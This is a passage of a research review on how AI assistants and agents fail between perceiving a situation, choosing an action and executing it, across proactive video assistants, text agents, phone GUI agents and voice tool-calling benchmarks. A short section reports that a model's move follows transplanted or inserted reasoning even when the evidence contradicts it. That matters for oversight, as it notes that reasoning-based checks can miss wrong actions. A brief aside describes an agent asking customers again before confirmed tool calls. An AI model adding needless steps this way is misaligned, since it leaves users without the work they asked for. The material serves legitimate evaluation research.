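Gemini's 80 overstates how well it knows when to help, which exaggerates the drop from knowing when to help to knowing what help to give. A model that usually answers yes will score well if help is usually needed. When the score gives equal weight to the moments that needed no help, the 80 falls to 56. Gemini also had the highest rate of false interventions among the commercial models in the test.

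### Training the timing separately

A more direct way to separate the stages is to improve one and leave the other unchanged. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention*, did this with an assistant made of two models. A small timing model watches the video and decides when to step in. A larger model, which they call the worker, then writes the reply or issues commands to a device. They compared the assistant before and after training the timing model on 20,258 videos, with the same worker in both cases.

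They ran the comparison twice, first with a specific goal for the assistant and then with only a broad role:

| Measure | Goal, before | Goal, after | Role, before | Role, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing F1 (%) | 30.5 | 42.4 | 28.7 | 33.5 |
| Mistimed replies per minute | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| Complete help given in time (0 to 1) | 0.083 | 0.143 | 0.049 | 0.123 |

The last row shows that the assistant gave 1.7 times as much complete help with a goal and 2.5 times as much with a role, even though the worker had learned nothing new. The number of mistimed replies also fell. Training therefore improved both coverage and restraint, which reminders did not.

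The results don't show whether the worker's individual replies got better. The worker may just have had more chances to reply inside a window. It may also have received its cue later in an event, after seeing more of the evidence, in which case bad timing caused some of the apparent failures of execution. A score of 0.143 means that most of the required help was still missing or incomplete even with better timing.

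Timing and content can also conflict during training. *EgoVoice* is both a benchmark and an assistant that watches through a wearer's camera and gives spoken guidance. Its developer trained the assistant from MiniCPM-o 4.5 in two stages. It first learned to imitate human instructors. It then produced ten responses to each clip, and training favoured those whose timing best matched the instructor's.

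The first stage raised timing F1 from 0.113 to 0.274 and the similarity of the model's remarks to the instructor's from 0.519 to 0.684, where 1 means the same meaning. The second stage raised timing F1 again, to 0.324, but similarity fell to 0.649. A more aggressive variant reached 0.345 on timing but fell to 0.617 on similarity, because the model spoke more often without saying much. A variant that rewarded timing and content together did worse on both than the first stage alone.

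Part of the fall in similarity may come from how it is measured, because the score covers only remarks that came at the right time, and the second stage caught more of those moments, perhaps including harder ones. People who watched clips from both versions showed no clear preference, with 36% choosing the second stage, 33% the first, and the rest calling it a tie.

When the developer withheld the written instructions for the task, both timing and content got worse, with timing F1 falling to 0.240 and similarity to 0.621. Knowing what comes next evidently helps an assistant decide both when to speak and what to say.

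### Correct help that comes too late

All these timing scores depend on when a reply begins, but a spoken reply also has to end in time. If an instructor says "not that screw, the longer one", the user needs the last three words to pick the right screw. *EgoVoice* therefore also checks whether the guidance ended before the user began the relevant action. Human instructors finished 1.7 seconds before the action on average. The assistant finished too late in 24% of its well-timed interventions after the first stage of training, and in 28% after the second.

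An older text-based assistant, ProAssist, did much worse once it had a synthetic voice. It made the same decisions about when to intervene, but 62% of its guidance ended after the user had already started. Its remarks averaged 16.6 words, compared with 7.8 for the new assistant. Wording is part of execution, but here it also determined whether the help came in time.

Slow replies have the same effect. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the commercial models GPT-6, Gemini and Claude took between 14.6 and 19.8 seconds on average to produce their first text, including network delays. The two-model assistant took about 1.1 seconds. When the goal was specific, GPT-6 gave slightly more complete help than the trained assistant, scoring 0.152 to the assistant's 0.143. But on a measure that also rewards promptness, GPT-6 scored 0.41 and the trained assistant 0.61. A score for completion alone may not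 reflect the delay at all. When the researchers tested guidance tasks with a small robot, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.76 for completion, although its timing was off by an average of 12.6 seconds.

In most failures, the assistant said nothing or said the wrong thing, rather than responding too late. *Omni-Life* rescored the recorded replies with every deadline extended by ten seconds. Success rates rose by 0.4 to 6 percentage points, and no model reached 24%. Each model still missed at least 93% of the interventions it had missed under the original deadlines.

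A fixed extension also treats every late reply alike. In one video, MOSS-VL was about two and a half seconds past the window when it announced that a lift door had opened, which helps only if the door is still open. The researchers recommend setting each deadline according to how long the help remains useful. News that the coffee is ready can wait ten seconds, but a warning about an open manhole has to reach the person before their next step.

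## Why a model that reads the situation correctly can still choose the wrong action

When an assistant speaks up at the right moment but gives the wrong help, it may have misheard or missed something, or it may have had every fact it needed and chosen badly. Recordings of live assistants seldom show which happened. For example, an assistant that books a meeting over a user's dentist appointment may have misread the calendar, or it may have read it correctly and booked the meeting anyway. Better hearing or a clearer record would fix only errors of perception.

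Text-only experiments make the two easier to separate, because the model works from a written record and has nothing to mishear.

### Two kinds of question about one record

In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) gave models written records of an agent partway through a task. Each record listed the goal, the agent's actions and observations so far, any rules, and the allowed next actions. The model had to pick one of those actions and also answer factual questions about the same record, such as whether the last action had worked, what the agent was carrying, or whether a policy permitted a certain step. It answered each question without seeing its other answers.

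The test set has 19,663 such records, from simulated households, text games, customer service and coding. Li and colleagues tested seventeen fast systems, none of which reasons in writing before it answers. Fourteen of them, including TypeSafe AI's commercial model JEV, are "System One" models, which assign a probability to each option on a list and write no text. For comparison, the researchers also tested GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model that does reason first. Every model chose from a list, so none could invent a tool.

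These are the results for the six most accurate systems, in percent:

| System | Every fact right | Action right | Wrong actions that followed correct reading | Error rate after correct reading | Error rate after a misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 94.3 | 88.4 | 85.2 | 10.5 | 29.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 88.8 | 81.1 | 80.9 | 17.2 | 32.2 |
| Eikos-27B | 85.0 | 79.5 | 77.7 | 18.7 | 30.5 |
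| Qwen3.8-27B | 84.8 | 79.3 | 78.0 | 19.1 | 30.1 |
| Clef-27B | 83.3 | 77.7 | 76.0 | 20.4 | 32.2 |
| JEV | 83.3 | 76.3 | 73.1 | 20.8 | 38.1 |

In 73% to 85% of the wrong actions, the model had answered every factual question correctly. That range is high partly because these models usually get the facts right. JEV got every fact right in 83.3% of the records, so if its reading did not affect its choices, about 83.3% of its errors would also have followed a correct reading. The actual share was lower because misreading makes a wrong action more likely.

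If JEV had read every record correctly but still erred as often as it does now after a correct reading, its error rate would have fallen from 23.7% to 20.8%. Under the same assumption, GPT-6.1's would have fallen from 11.6% to 10.5%. Most of the errors therefore need an explanation other than misreading the facts that the researchers asked about.

Li and colleagues changed one field in a customer's record so that the policy required a different tool call. JEV, Clef, Gemma and Qwen3.8-27B answered every factual question about the changed records correctly. Yet they changed their tool call in only 22% (Clef) to 57% (Qwen3.8-27B) of 83 matched comparisons. An assistant with this fault could correctly report that the dentist appointment had moved to Friday and still act as if it were on Thursday.

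### When the answers are enough to act on

A model can answer every question correctly and still lack a fact that nobody asked about. Suppose a woman agrees to meet a colleague on Friday at three, and a tester asks her assistant whether she agreed to that time and whether her calendar has an entry then. Both answers are yes if she has a dentist appointment at three, but also if her colleague has already added the meeting to her calendar. The assistant should warn her in the first case and stay silent in the second. These answers don't determine the right action, so a wrong action after them doesn't prove that the model chose badly.

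Li and colleagues therefore propose a test of the questions themselves, which needs no model. Take all the states of the world in which the correct answers are the same. The questions are sufficient if at least one action is right in every one of those states. If G(s) is the set of right actions in state s, and S is the group of states that share the same answers, the condition is:

the intersection of G(s) over all s in S is not empty

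All the states in the group must share a right action, and it is not enough for every pair to share one. For example, if the right actions in three states are A or B, B or C, and A or C, each pair of states has a right action in common, but no action is right in all three.

A researcher can check every possible state in a small artificial world, but with records from real tasks, failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that none exists. Li and colleagues therefore built 1,200 test records that pass by design. Passing means that the answers are enough to choose correctly, but a model may not use them when it chooses.

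### An example with ordered rules

Some of the built records concern a household robot, and the others concern a support agent with a refund policy. Each record has four rules in a fixed order and a default action. The model must apply the first rule whose condition holds, or take the default action if none does. The events in the record establish eight yes-or-no facts, and later events overturn some of them. Only four of the facts matter to the rules. The other four are distractions, each with a plausible action that no rule calls for. The four relevant facts can combine in 16 ways, and each combination has exactly one right action.

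The woman's calendar assistant could have rules of the same kind:

1. If the new meeting clashes with a medical appointment, warn her.
2. If it clashes with anything else, ask which of the two she wants to keep.
3. If it falls outside working hours, ask her to confirm.
4. If it has no location, ask for one.

Otherwise, add the meeting to the calendar.

The record first shows a dentist appointment on Thursday at three. In a message further down, the clinic moves it to Friday at three, when the calendar also lists a team call. The colleague hasn't said where they will meet, but he has mentioned that Friday is his birthday.

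The conditions of rules 1, 2 and 4 all hold, so the assistant should apply rule 1 and warn her about the dentist. If it asks whether she wants to keep the meeting or the team call, it has skipped rule 1. If it sets a birthday reminder, it has acted on a true fact that no rule mentions. If it adds the meeting, it has used the default even though a rule applied.

An assistant that missed the clinic's message would also ask about the team call, because it would believe the dentist appointment was on Thursday. An assistant that knew the appointment was on Friday but skipped rule 1 would do the same thing. Only a separate question about the appointment date would distinguish the two.

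### Facts scattered through a record

On the built records, Li and colleagues varied what the model saw before it chose. These are the shares of right actions, in percent:

| What the model saw | JEV | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| A list of the eight facts, without the record | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| The record | 79.1 | 79.7 |
| The record and the four relevant facts | 97.4 | 96.7 |
| The record and the four irrelevant facts | 75.1 | 70.5 |
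| The record and the model's own earlier answers | 96.8 | 95.5 |

Both models could find the relevant facts in the record almost perfectly when asked about them one at a time, and could also apply the rules to a list of facts. But when they had to do both together, about a fifth of their actions were wrong.

JEV's score rose from 79.1% to 96.8% when it was given its own answers. Those answers came from the same record, so they contained only facts JEV could already find. They helped because they put those facts in one place. A list of the irrelevant facts made both models worse, so extra text alone doesn't explain the gain.

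JEV made 251 errors when it saw only the record, and it never applied a rule whose condition was false. In 125 cases it skipped an earlier rule and applied a later one whose condition also held. In 103 it acted on a distraction, and in 23 it used the default when a rule applied. Moving the relevant events to the end of the record, in rule order, raised its score by 7.9 percentage points, and removing the distractions raised it by 7.8. Neither change came close to closing the 21-point gap.

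The most effective fix was to have an ordinary program, instead of the model, choose the action by applying the rules to JEV's answers. With this change, 99.6% of the actions were correct. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, similarly recommends using an external interpreter when a model can write a correct algorithm but fails to carry it out. A calendar assistant with fixed rules could work this way, with the model reading the situation and a program choosing the action. However, someone would have to write the rules first, and few people have written down when they can be interrupted.

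Some fast models don't have this weakness. Gemma chose correctly in 99.1% of cases when given only the record, and four of the System One models scored between 95% and 98%.

### True facts that lead the wrong way

Clef, an open model from Cloudflare, made the same kinds of wrong choice as JEV, but for a different reason. Removing the distractions raised its score by 33 points, to 92.4%. Most of its errors were actions that matched a true fact but did not match any rule, like the birthday reminder.

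Adding Clef's own answers to the record raised its score by 15 points, nearly as much as the 18 that JEV gained, but only to 74.7%. The answers matched the correct ones in 1,197 of the 1,200 records, so they weren't the problem. The record still contained the irrelevant facts, which probably continued to draw Clef away from the rules, an effect Li and colleagues call capture.

An assistant that listens all day hears far more irrelevant facts than these records contain. Giving a model like Clef a summary of the relevant facts may not be enough. It might also need the rest of the transcript removed from its input before it chooses an action.

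### Knowing the facts but not the next step

In the built records, the rules specify what to do. Most real tasks have no such rules, so the agent has to work out the next stage itself. Li and colleagues studied this on 644 records from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. A typical chore is to find an object, heat it and put it somewhere. The next stage, or sub-goal, might be to search for the object, fetch it or take it to the microwave.

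JEV chose correctly in 71.6% of these records. Giving it the facts a planner would need, such as where it had last seen each object and which places it had not yet visited, added 5.3 points. Telling it the next sub-goal added 16.3 points, and giving it both raised its score to 92.9%.

When asked for the right sub-goal, JEV identified it only 66.8% of the time. In 41% of its 183 errors, it got every fact right but the sub-goal wrong. In another 37%, it gave the right facts and the right sub-goal in separate answers but still chose the wrong action.

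Giving the model more facts sometimes made its choices worse. In some records, the agent had already seen one object it needed but not another. When Gemma was given a list of the places it hadn't visited, it went to search them when it should have fetched the object it had seen, and its score on those records fell from 65.9% to 34.1%.

The sub-goal explanation works less well for stronger models. Naming the sub-goal added only about 6 points for Clef, Gemma and Qwen3.8-27B. GPT-6.1 picked the researchers' sub-goal in only 35.2% of the records but the right action in 95.3%, so it evidently doesn't solve these chores through the stages the researchers defined.

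### Errors that may not be bad choices

The large gain from a list of facts appeared only on the built records. On 2,783 records from the main test set, the correct answers to the factual questions added 2.9 to 7.1 points for all but two of the fast systems, and 1.3 points for GPT-6.1. JEV gained 2.1 points from its own answers, but it gained 1.8 from seeing the questions alone. Its answers corrected about a third of the actions it had got wrong after reading the situation correctly, but they also spoiled a small share of the much larger number of actions it had got right.

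These records don't pass the sufficiency test. A model that reads one correctly but acts wrongly may have chosen poorly, or it may have lacked a fact or a plan that the questions didn't cover. The 73% to 85% figure includes both cases.

Some of the actions that the benchmark marked wrong were good moves. In the three simulators, Li and colleagues calculated how many extra steps each of these actions added, using the shortest way to finish from there. When GPT-6.1 read the situation correctly but chose an action marked wrong, that action was as good as the reference action 34% of the time in the household simulator, 64% in the grid world and 96% in the cooking game. Many of the real errors were minor. In the household simulator, 86% to 90% of the fast systems' errors added at most one step.

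In customer service tasks, GPT-6.1 lost marks for being cautious. When the reference action was a tool call, usually one the customer had just confirmed, the model wrote to the customer instead in 16.7% of cases and looked something up again in another 5.3%. A company might prefer this caution to an agent that changes bookings too readily.

Fourteen of the fast systems all read every fact correctly but chose the wrong action on the same 141 records. By chance, we would expect no such records. The researchers conclude that something about these records makes them hard, but overly strict reference answers would produce the same pattern. GPT-6.1 matched the reference answer on 40% of the 141, so a more careful model can find the answer to at least some of them. Faulty factual labels have the opposite effect, lowering the measured share of errors that follow a correct reading. When the researchers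 left out 398 household records with such labels, that share rose for every model they checked.

GPT-6.1 also behaved differently on the built records. It chose correctly in 92.8% of them. It had all four relevant facts right in only 26 of its 86 errors, and in 62 of the errors it applied a rule whose condition was false. Adding its own answers to the record raised its accuracy only to 93.1%, because those answers repeated its misreadings. Writing out its reasoning may already have helped GPT-6.1 in the way the list of facts helped JEV, which would leave misreading as its main source of error. GPT-6.1 also differs from the other models in size and training, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

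### Estimating what a model knows from its activations

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to measure a model's knowledge without relying on its answers. They tested OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b in a text-only maze, a nine-by-nine grid where an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At every step, the model received the whole map and chose to move left, right, up or down. It made 3,194 moves over 200 runs.

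The researchers trained small classifiers, known as probes, on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The probes estimated how likely the agent was to be in each position, with or without the key, and with the door open or shut. Okcu and colleagues call this estimate the model's belief. They also inferred from its moves how much it seemed to value reaching each state. The belief-action gap is then:

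gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the move it made

In the researchers' constructed example, moving up has an expected value of 3.95, but the agent moves right, which has an expected value of 2.47, so the gap is 1.48. Both values are averages over the states in the estimated belief.

The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned in writing, so its moves became more consistent with its estimated beliefs. However, those beliefs became less precise. On states outside their training data, the probes located the agent exactly in 34.8% of cases before the reasoning and 13.1% after it.

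The smaller gap is weaker evidence of improvement than it seems. The researchers fitted the values to the model's own moves, separately for moves made with and without reasoning. The fitted values predicted 45.2% of the moves made after reasoning but only 29.2% of those made without it, little better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Values that fit the moves better tend to make those moves look more sensible, so the gap can shrink even if the model hasn't improved.

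The same study has simpler evidence that a model can act against what it knows. In three cases the model walked into a wall even though, when asked, it correctly said the way was blocked. Three cases are too few to show how often this happens. The researchers also tracked which move the model favoured as it reasoned. It switched from a good move to a worse one 161 times. In 66 of those switches, it correctly answered all six questions about its surroundings, the key and the door both before and after switching.

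### Transplanted reasoning

To find out what controls the move, Okcu and colleagues combined the map from one decision with reasoning the model had written for another decision that had ended in a different move. For 396 such pairs, they gave the model the first 10%, 50% or 90% of that reasoning and then made it choose a move.

Although the correct map was in its input throughout, the model on average gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move from the borrowed reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had made when it reasoned about the map itself. With 90% of the borrowed text in place, it chose the borrowed move in 68.9% of the pairs.

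Adding a single sentence stating that the model's second choice was the correct move could have a similar effect. The model switched to that choice every time when it had been less than 70% sure of its eventual move, and 62.5% of the time when it had been at least 95% sure. A neutral sentence changed its choice in 9.6% of cases.

If this holds for assistants with a thinking mode, a wrong date in the reasoning could end up in the tool call even when the model can see the right date in the calendar. Checking the call against the reasoning would not reveal the error, so a developer would have to check the call against the calendar.

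### The bandit experiment

An earlier text-only experiment seems to show the opposite, with a model reasoning correctly and then ignoring its reasoning. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) used a bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly presses one of several buttons with unknown average rewards. Pressing the best button so far earns points now, while trying others may reveal a better one.

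They told Gemma2 27B, a model from 2024, to follow a standard method called UCB, for "upper confidence bound". It gives each button a score:

score = average reward so far + √(2 × ln(t) ÷ n)

Here t is the number of the current step and n is how many times the player has pressed that button. The second term is a bonus for buttons with few presses, and it is infinite for a button the player hasn't tried. The player presses the button with the highest score.

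The model played 64 games of 50 steps each. Schmied and colleagues counted its reasoning as correct if its calculations gave the right button the highest score, and 87% of it was correct. Even after correct reasoning, the model usually chose greedily, pressing the best of the buttons it had already tried. In the main results, it made the greedy choice 58% of the time after correct reasoning and the optimal choice 21% of the time. The paper's figures are inconsistent, since the introduction gives 64% for greedy choices and an appendix gives 89% for correct reasoning, but greedy choices far outnumber optimal ones on any of them.

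The one full response in the paper makes the result less puzzling. The model calculated scores of 1.17 for the blue button, 1.47 for the green one and infinity for the untried buttons, which it wrote that it would explore later. It then wrote that green had the highest score and pressed green. Schmied and colleagues count this as knowing what to do because the calculated scores favour an untried button. But the model's written conclusion was wrong, and its action followed that conclusion.

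One response can't show how often this happened, but it fits the transplant experiment, in which the move usually followed the text before it. In both cases the action agreed with the nearby reasoning, and the error had occurred earlier.

*PaperGuide* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with three buttons on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. The model reasoned correctly in only 13.7% of the steps, and pressed the right button in 41.6% of those. After it was trained to draft a plan before acting, the figures rose to 16.5% and 50.3%. The model often pressed the wrong button after reasoning correctly, but its bigger problem was that it seldom reasoned correctly.

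### Three meanings of "knowing"

These experiments don't measure the same thing:

| Study | What counts as knowing | What the measure can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Correct answers to separate factual questions | The model may not use those facts when it chooses |
| Okcu and colleagues | What a probe can predict from the model's activations | The probe may find information that has no effect on the move |
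| Schmied and colleagues | Scores in the model's own reasoning that favour the right button | The reasoning may go on to draw the wrong conclusion |

The woman's assistant could know about the dentist appointment in any one of these ways and not the others. It could give the correct time when asked, without looking at the calendar before it spoke. Its activations could contain the correct time even if it gave the wrong one when asked. Or it could write the correct time in its reasoning and then conclude she was free.

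The first two measures can give different results for the same model. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tested three open models on text-only games with hidden information, including a simplified form of poker. Probes usually estimated the hidden information, such as an opponent's card, more accurately than the models did when asked. Playing optimally on those estimates would have raised the models' winnings in about 95% of games.

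Yet putting the estimates into the prompt did not consistently make the models play better, while JEV recovered almost fully once it was given its own answers. This may be because JEV had an explicit list of rules to apply, but a poker player who knows the odds still has to work out how to use them.

In the constructed records, rules determined the right action, so an error meant choosing the wrong one. In open tasks, an agent can also choose a sensible kind of action and overdo it. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) had text-only agents restock a supply chain for 26 simulated weeks, and graded the reasons they gave each week separately from their results. In the weeks when they had correctly diagnosed the problem, two of the models ran out of stock less often than any of the others. But their responses cost more than the losses they prevented, and both models did worse overall than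 a simple restocking rule.

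## Turning a correct intention into an exact command

Once an agent has chosen the right action, it still has to express it in a form that software can carry out. "Move the meeting to half past four" has to become a tap on one spot on a screen, or a tool call with a specific date and time. This takes grounding, which means tying a word or an intention to the exact object, screen position, record or sound it refers to. If a user says "the Friday one", the agent has to identify the meeting before it issues the command, because a calendar program changes whichever entry the command specifies and won't work out which one was meant, as a colleague usually could.

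### From reasoning to a tap

Phone agents make this last step easy to see, because many of them write out their reasoning before each action and every tap has coordinates. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, checked whether the reasoning and the action agreed. At each step the agent received an instruction and a screenshot, wrote some reasoning, and chose one action, such as a tap, a scroll or some text to type. The researchers scored each step twice:

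- Exact match is 1 if the agent's action has the same type and details as the reference action, and 0 otherwise.
- Ground-truth alignment is 1 if the agent's reasoning implies the reference action, whatever the agent then did, and 0 otherwise.

For taps, "exact" allows some leeway. In one step that counted as a match, the agent tapped about 50 pixels from the reference point.

Suppose the woman with the dentist appointment asks her phone to move a meeting to half past four. The screen shows a list of times, with 16:00 directly above 16:30, and the reference action is a tap on 16:30. The two scores can combine in four ways:

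| Time chosen in the reasoning | Time tapped | Exact match | Alignment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16:30 | 16:30 | 1 | 1 | Both right |
| 16:30 | 16:00 | 0 | 1 | Execution gap |
| 16:00 | 16:00 | 0 | 0 | Both wrong |
| 16:00 | 16:30 | 1 | 0 | Reasoning gap |

Dong and colleagues tested six agents, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on three collections of phone tasks. In 14 of the 18 agent-collection pairs, alignment was higher than exact match, so execution gaps were more common than reasoning gaps. The difference was largest for GUI-Owl-7B on CAGUI, a collection of tasks in Chinese apps. The agent's reasoning implied the right action on 79.9% of steps, but it took the right action on only 61.0%.

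The researchers conclude that the agents' main difficulty is turning reasoning into action. Their comparison of execution gaps with reasoning gaps doesn't establish this, because in a reasoning gap the agent still acts correctly. To explain the failures, we have to compare execution gaps with the steps on which both the reasoning and the action were wrong. Execution gaps make up between 15% and 56% of the wrong actions, and more than half only for the two GUI-Owl agents on CAGUI. In the other 16 pairs of agent and benchmark, most wrong actions followed wrong reasoning.

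The closest counterpart to the decision-execution gap is the share of correctly reasoned steps on which the agent still took the wrong action. This was 27% for GUI-Owl-7B on CAGUI but only 3% for AgentCPM-GUI, which was trained on Chinese apps. Familiarity with the screens seems to help a great deal.

Increasing the model's size helps less. In a separate comparison, the researchers ran versions of one agent, UI-TARS, with 2, 7 and 72 billion parameters. They report that execution gaps became rarer as the models grew, but still affected more than 10% of steps in the 72-billion versions. This seems inconsistent with their detailed results, which put the 7-billion versions at about 9% on the same tasks. The largest model still had execution gaps in both sets of figures.

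### Right actions after wrong reasoning

In the other four pairs, two with AgentCPM-GUI and two with different versions of UI-TARS, exact match was higher than alignment. On the AITZ collection, AgentCPM-GUI took the right action on 9.4% of steps even though its reasoning implied a different one. On another 3.5%, its reasoning implied the right action but it took a wrong one.

Dong and colleagues think these agents learned shortcuts in training. An agent that has seen many similar screens may take the usual action regardless of its reasoning. That would be a problem for anyone who approves actions by reading the reasoning, because the agent would make a different tap from the one described.

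In one published example, a user wanted to hear news podcasts in the New York Times app, but the agent had ended up on the health page. The agent wrote that it would click the back button in the top left corner, then pressed the phone's own back key, which was the reference action. Its intention to go back was right, and the strict matching rule counts this as a reasoning gap only because the agent named a different button.

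### A model that reads the reasoning

Dong and colleagues used AgentCPM-GUI, one of the six agents in the test, to determine which action a piece of reasoning implies. It receives the screenshot along with the reasoning, because the text "click the confirm button below" doesn't give the button's exact position.

A capable evaluator model that sees the screen may fill in what the agent's reasoning left out. Suppose an agent writes only that it needs to save the change, then taps the wrong one of three unlabelled icons. The evaluator recognises the save icon, so the step counts as correct reasoning with a failed execution, although the agent may never have known which icon to tap. The widest gaps appear where this is most likely. On CAGUI, AgentCPM-GUI chose the right action on 91% of the steps when it worked as an agent, far more than any other agent tested.

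As the researchers define it, the evaluator receives the reasoning, the screen and the history but not the user's instruction, so it can't easily solve the step by itself. This restriction could also create false reasoning gaps. When AgentCPM-GUI evaluated its own reasoning on CAGUI, it arrived at the right action on only 85% of the steps.

The main evidence for the evaluator's accuracy is a comparison with people. Two annotators judged the reasoning in each of 1,800 sampled steps, and the evaluator agreed with their shared verdict 77% to 94% of the time, depending on the agent and the tasks. That agreement is respectable, but the errors are about as large as the execution gap itself. For GUI-Owl-7B on CAGUI, the evaluator disagreed with the annotators on 21% of the sampled steps, and the execution gap was 22%. Some of those errors would have hidden real execution gaps and others would have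 produced false ones, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

The annotators also saw the correct target highlighted on the screenshot, so they could fill in vague reasoning just as the evaluator could. The researchers dropped about 370 steps on which the annotators disagreed or couldn't decide, and these probably included much of the vaguest reasoning. The check shows that the evaluator interprets clear reasoning much as people do, but it gives little evidence about the vague cases that prompted the objection.

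### Deciding when to look

A phone agent gets a new screenshot at every step, but a home robot has to decide when to look and what to look at. If its owner asks whether a plant looks healthy and the robot doesn't look at the plant, it can only guess.

*A Modern System Recipe for Situated Embodied Human–Robot Conversation* (Lee, Gillet and colleagues, 2026) connected commercial speech models to Jibo, a small social robot. The models could call tools to make the robot face a person, fix its gaze on an object, search its stored views of the room, or request the current camera image. Two annotators marked which tools the robot should have used at each turn. Precision is the share of a model's calls that the annotators had marked, and recall is the share of the marked calls that the model made.

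Averaged over the four tools, OpenAI's realtime model had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.62, and Gemini Live had 0.84 and 0.60. The robot faced the person by default, so it never missed a turn that required this, which raised both recall averages. Without the tool for facing the person, recall falls to 0.50 for OpenAI's model and 0.46 for Gemini. Every time either model requested a camera image, the annotators agreed that it needed one, but both models failed to request one on about four in ten of the turns that required it.

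The models did worst at fixing their gaze on an object, with recall of 0.19 and 0.17. The annotators often disagreed about whether the robot should search for an object or fix its gaze on it, and their overall agreement was only 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study also had only six short videos for each full system, so the exact figures could easily change. Still, all the other recall figures also suggest that the models look too seldom.

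### Hesitations and changes of mind

Speech adds a difficulty that screens don't have, because the speaker can change a value halfway through a sentence. If a user says, "Make it Friday at three, no, half past four," the assistant must put half past four, not three, in the tool call.

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*, tested this with 100 recordings of 12 people making requests in their own words. The systems had to call simulated tools for tasks such as booking flights, changing payments and exchanging orders. The score for choosing tools is an F1, which penalises both missing and unnecessary calls, and a model judged the arguments. The last two columns give the share of requests on which the system made every call correctly:

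| System | Choice of tools | Arguments | All correct | All correct after a self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 0.876 | 0.680 | 0.600 | 0.588 |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 0.817 | 0.588 | 0.540 | 0.353 |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 0.786 | 0.593 | 0.490 | 0.471 |
| Whisper and GPT-4o | 0.803 | 0.562 | 0.450 | 0.176 |
| Grok | 0.797 | 0.542 | 0.430 | 0.294 |
| Ultravox | 0.794 | 0.513 | 0.410 | 0.353 |

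Every system scored higher on choosing tools than on filling in their arguments, by 0.19 to 0.28, although the two scores measure different things and aren't strictly comparable. The survey *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (Negi, Rawat and Jain, 2026) cites a report with a similar pattern for NVIDIA's NemotronLabs VoiceChat. That model scored 82.5% on choosing tools but got the tools and all their arguments right only 33.0% of the time.

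Every system scored above its own average on requests with hesitations and below it on requests with self-corrections. These groups are small, though. The published scores are consistent with 10 recordings with hesitations and 17 with self-corrections, so a single recording would move a system's score by 10 points in the first group and 6 in the second.

The system may have trouble with corrections because it acts too soon. *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) uses the term "commitment boundary" for the moment when a provisional interpretation becomes a stored fact, a plan or a command. An assistant that crosses this boundary after "Friday at three" will book the wrong time, even if it hears the correction that follows. If it has only searched for open slots, it can safely search again, but someone has to undo a booking.

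Lin and colleagues found that Grok called a tool before the speaker had finished in 41.6% of cases, compared with 10.8% for GPT-Realtime, which handled corrections best. The system that transcribed speech with Whisper and passed the text to GPT-4o handled them worst. It began talking over the speaker in 33% of its responses, so it may sometimes have cut the speaker off before the correction came.

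### The same tasks in text and in speech

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) converts 278 customer-service tasks from text to speech. The agent talks with a simulated caller and has to leave the company's database in the right state. GPT-5 with reasoning completed 85% of the tasks in text. Voice systems from Google, OpenAI and xAI completed 31% to 51% when the caller spoke clearly with an American accent, and 26% to 38% with varied accents, noise and interruptions.

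The fall from 85% combines the effect of speech with the effect of switching from GPT-5 to different models. GPT-4.1, a text model that doesn't reason first, completed 54% of the tasks, only three points more than the best voice system with clear speech. On telecom tasks, xAI's voice agent beat GPT-4.1 by 58% to 34%. Much of the fall may therefore come from comparing a model that reasons with models that have to answer at once.

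To find out what went wrong, two raters examined 91 failed conversations. The tasks came from two groups: those that text models could do but most voice systems couldn't, even with clear speech, and those that most voice systems could do with clear speech but not under realistic conditions. The raters traced 79% of the failures in the first group and 90% in the second to the agent. Those percentages say nothing about whether the agent could hear. They separate the agent's errors from the simulated caller's, and mishearing counts as an error by the agent. The breakdown of the agent's errors is more useful:

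| First serious error by the agent | Failed with clear speech | Failed under realistic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 13 | 16 |
| Mishearing | 10 | 16 |
| Hallucination | 6 | 6 |
| No response, or out of time | 5 | 5 |

Mishearing accounts for 29% of the agent's errors in the first group and 37% in the second. It could have affected more conversations than these figures suggest, or hidden other faults, because the raters labelled only the first serious error. Many calls broke down at the identity check, where agents got names and email addresses wrong even after the caller had spelled them. A call that ends there provides no evidence of whether the agent would have reasoned correctly later.

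*DUPLEXWORLD* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem directly in five newer commercial systems. Over a simulated phone line, the systems misheard about one in six of the details callers spoke to prove their identity. The study has no text version of its tasks, so it can't show how much working in speech lowered the systems' success rates.

An agent that hears more accurately doesn't necessarily complete more tasks. GPT-Realtime-2.1 had the lowest error rate on identity details, at 10.4%, and completed 43% of the tasks. Grok Voice Think Fast had a higher error rate, at 14.4%, but completed 49%. GPT-Realtime-2.1's success rate also ranged from 20% in banking to 67% in travel, over the same kind of phone line.

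### The same model in text and in speech

Two other studies avoid the flaw in the comparison with GPT-5 by testing the same model under both conditions. *SpeechGym* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen3-Omni customer-service tasks in text and in speech. The model misheard a value in 32% of the spoken runs and made the equivalent error in 2% of the written ones. When it made this error, it typically picked the right tool and field but filled in a wrong value, then repeated the failed call until it ran out of steps.

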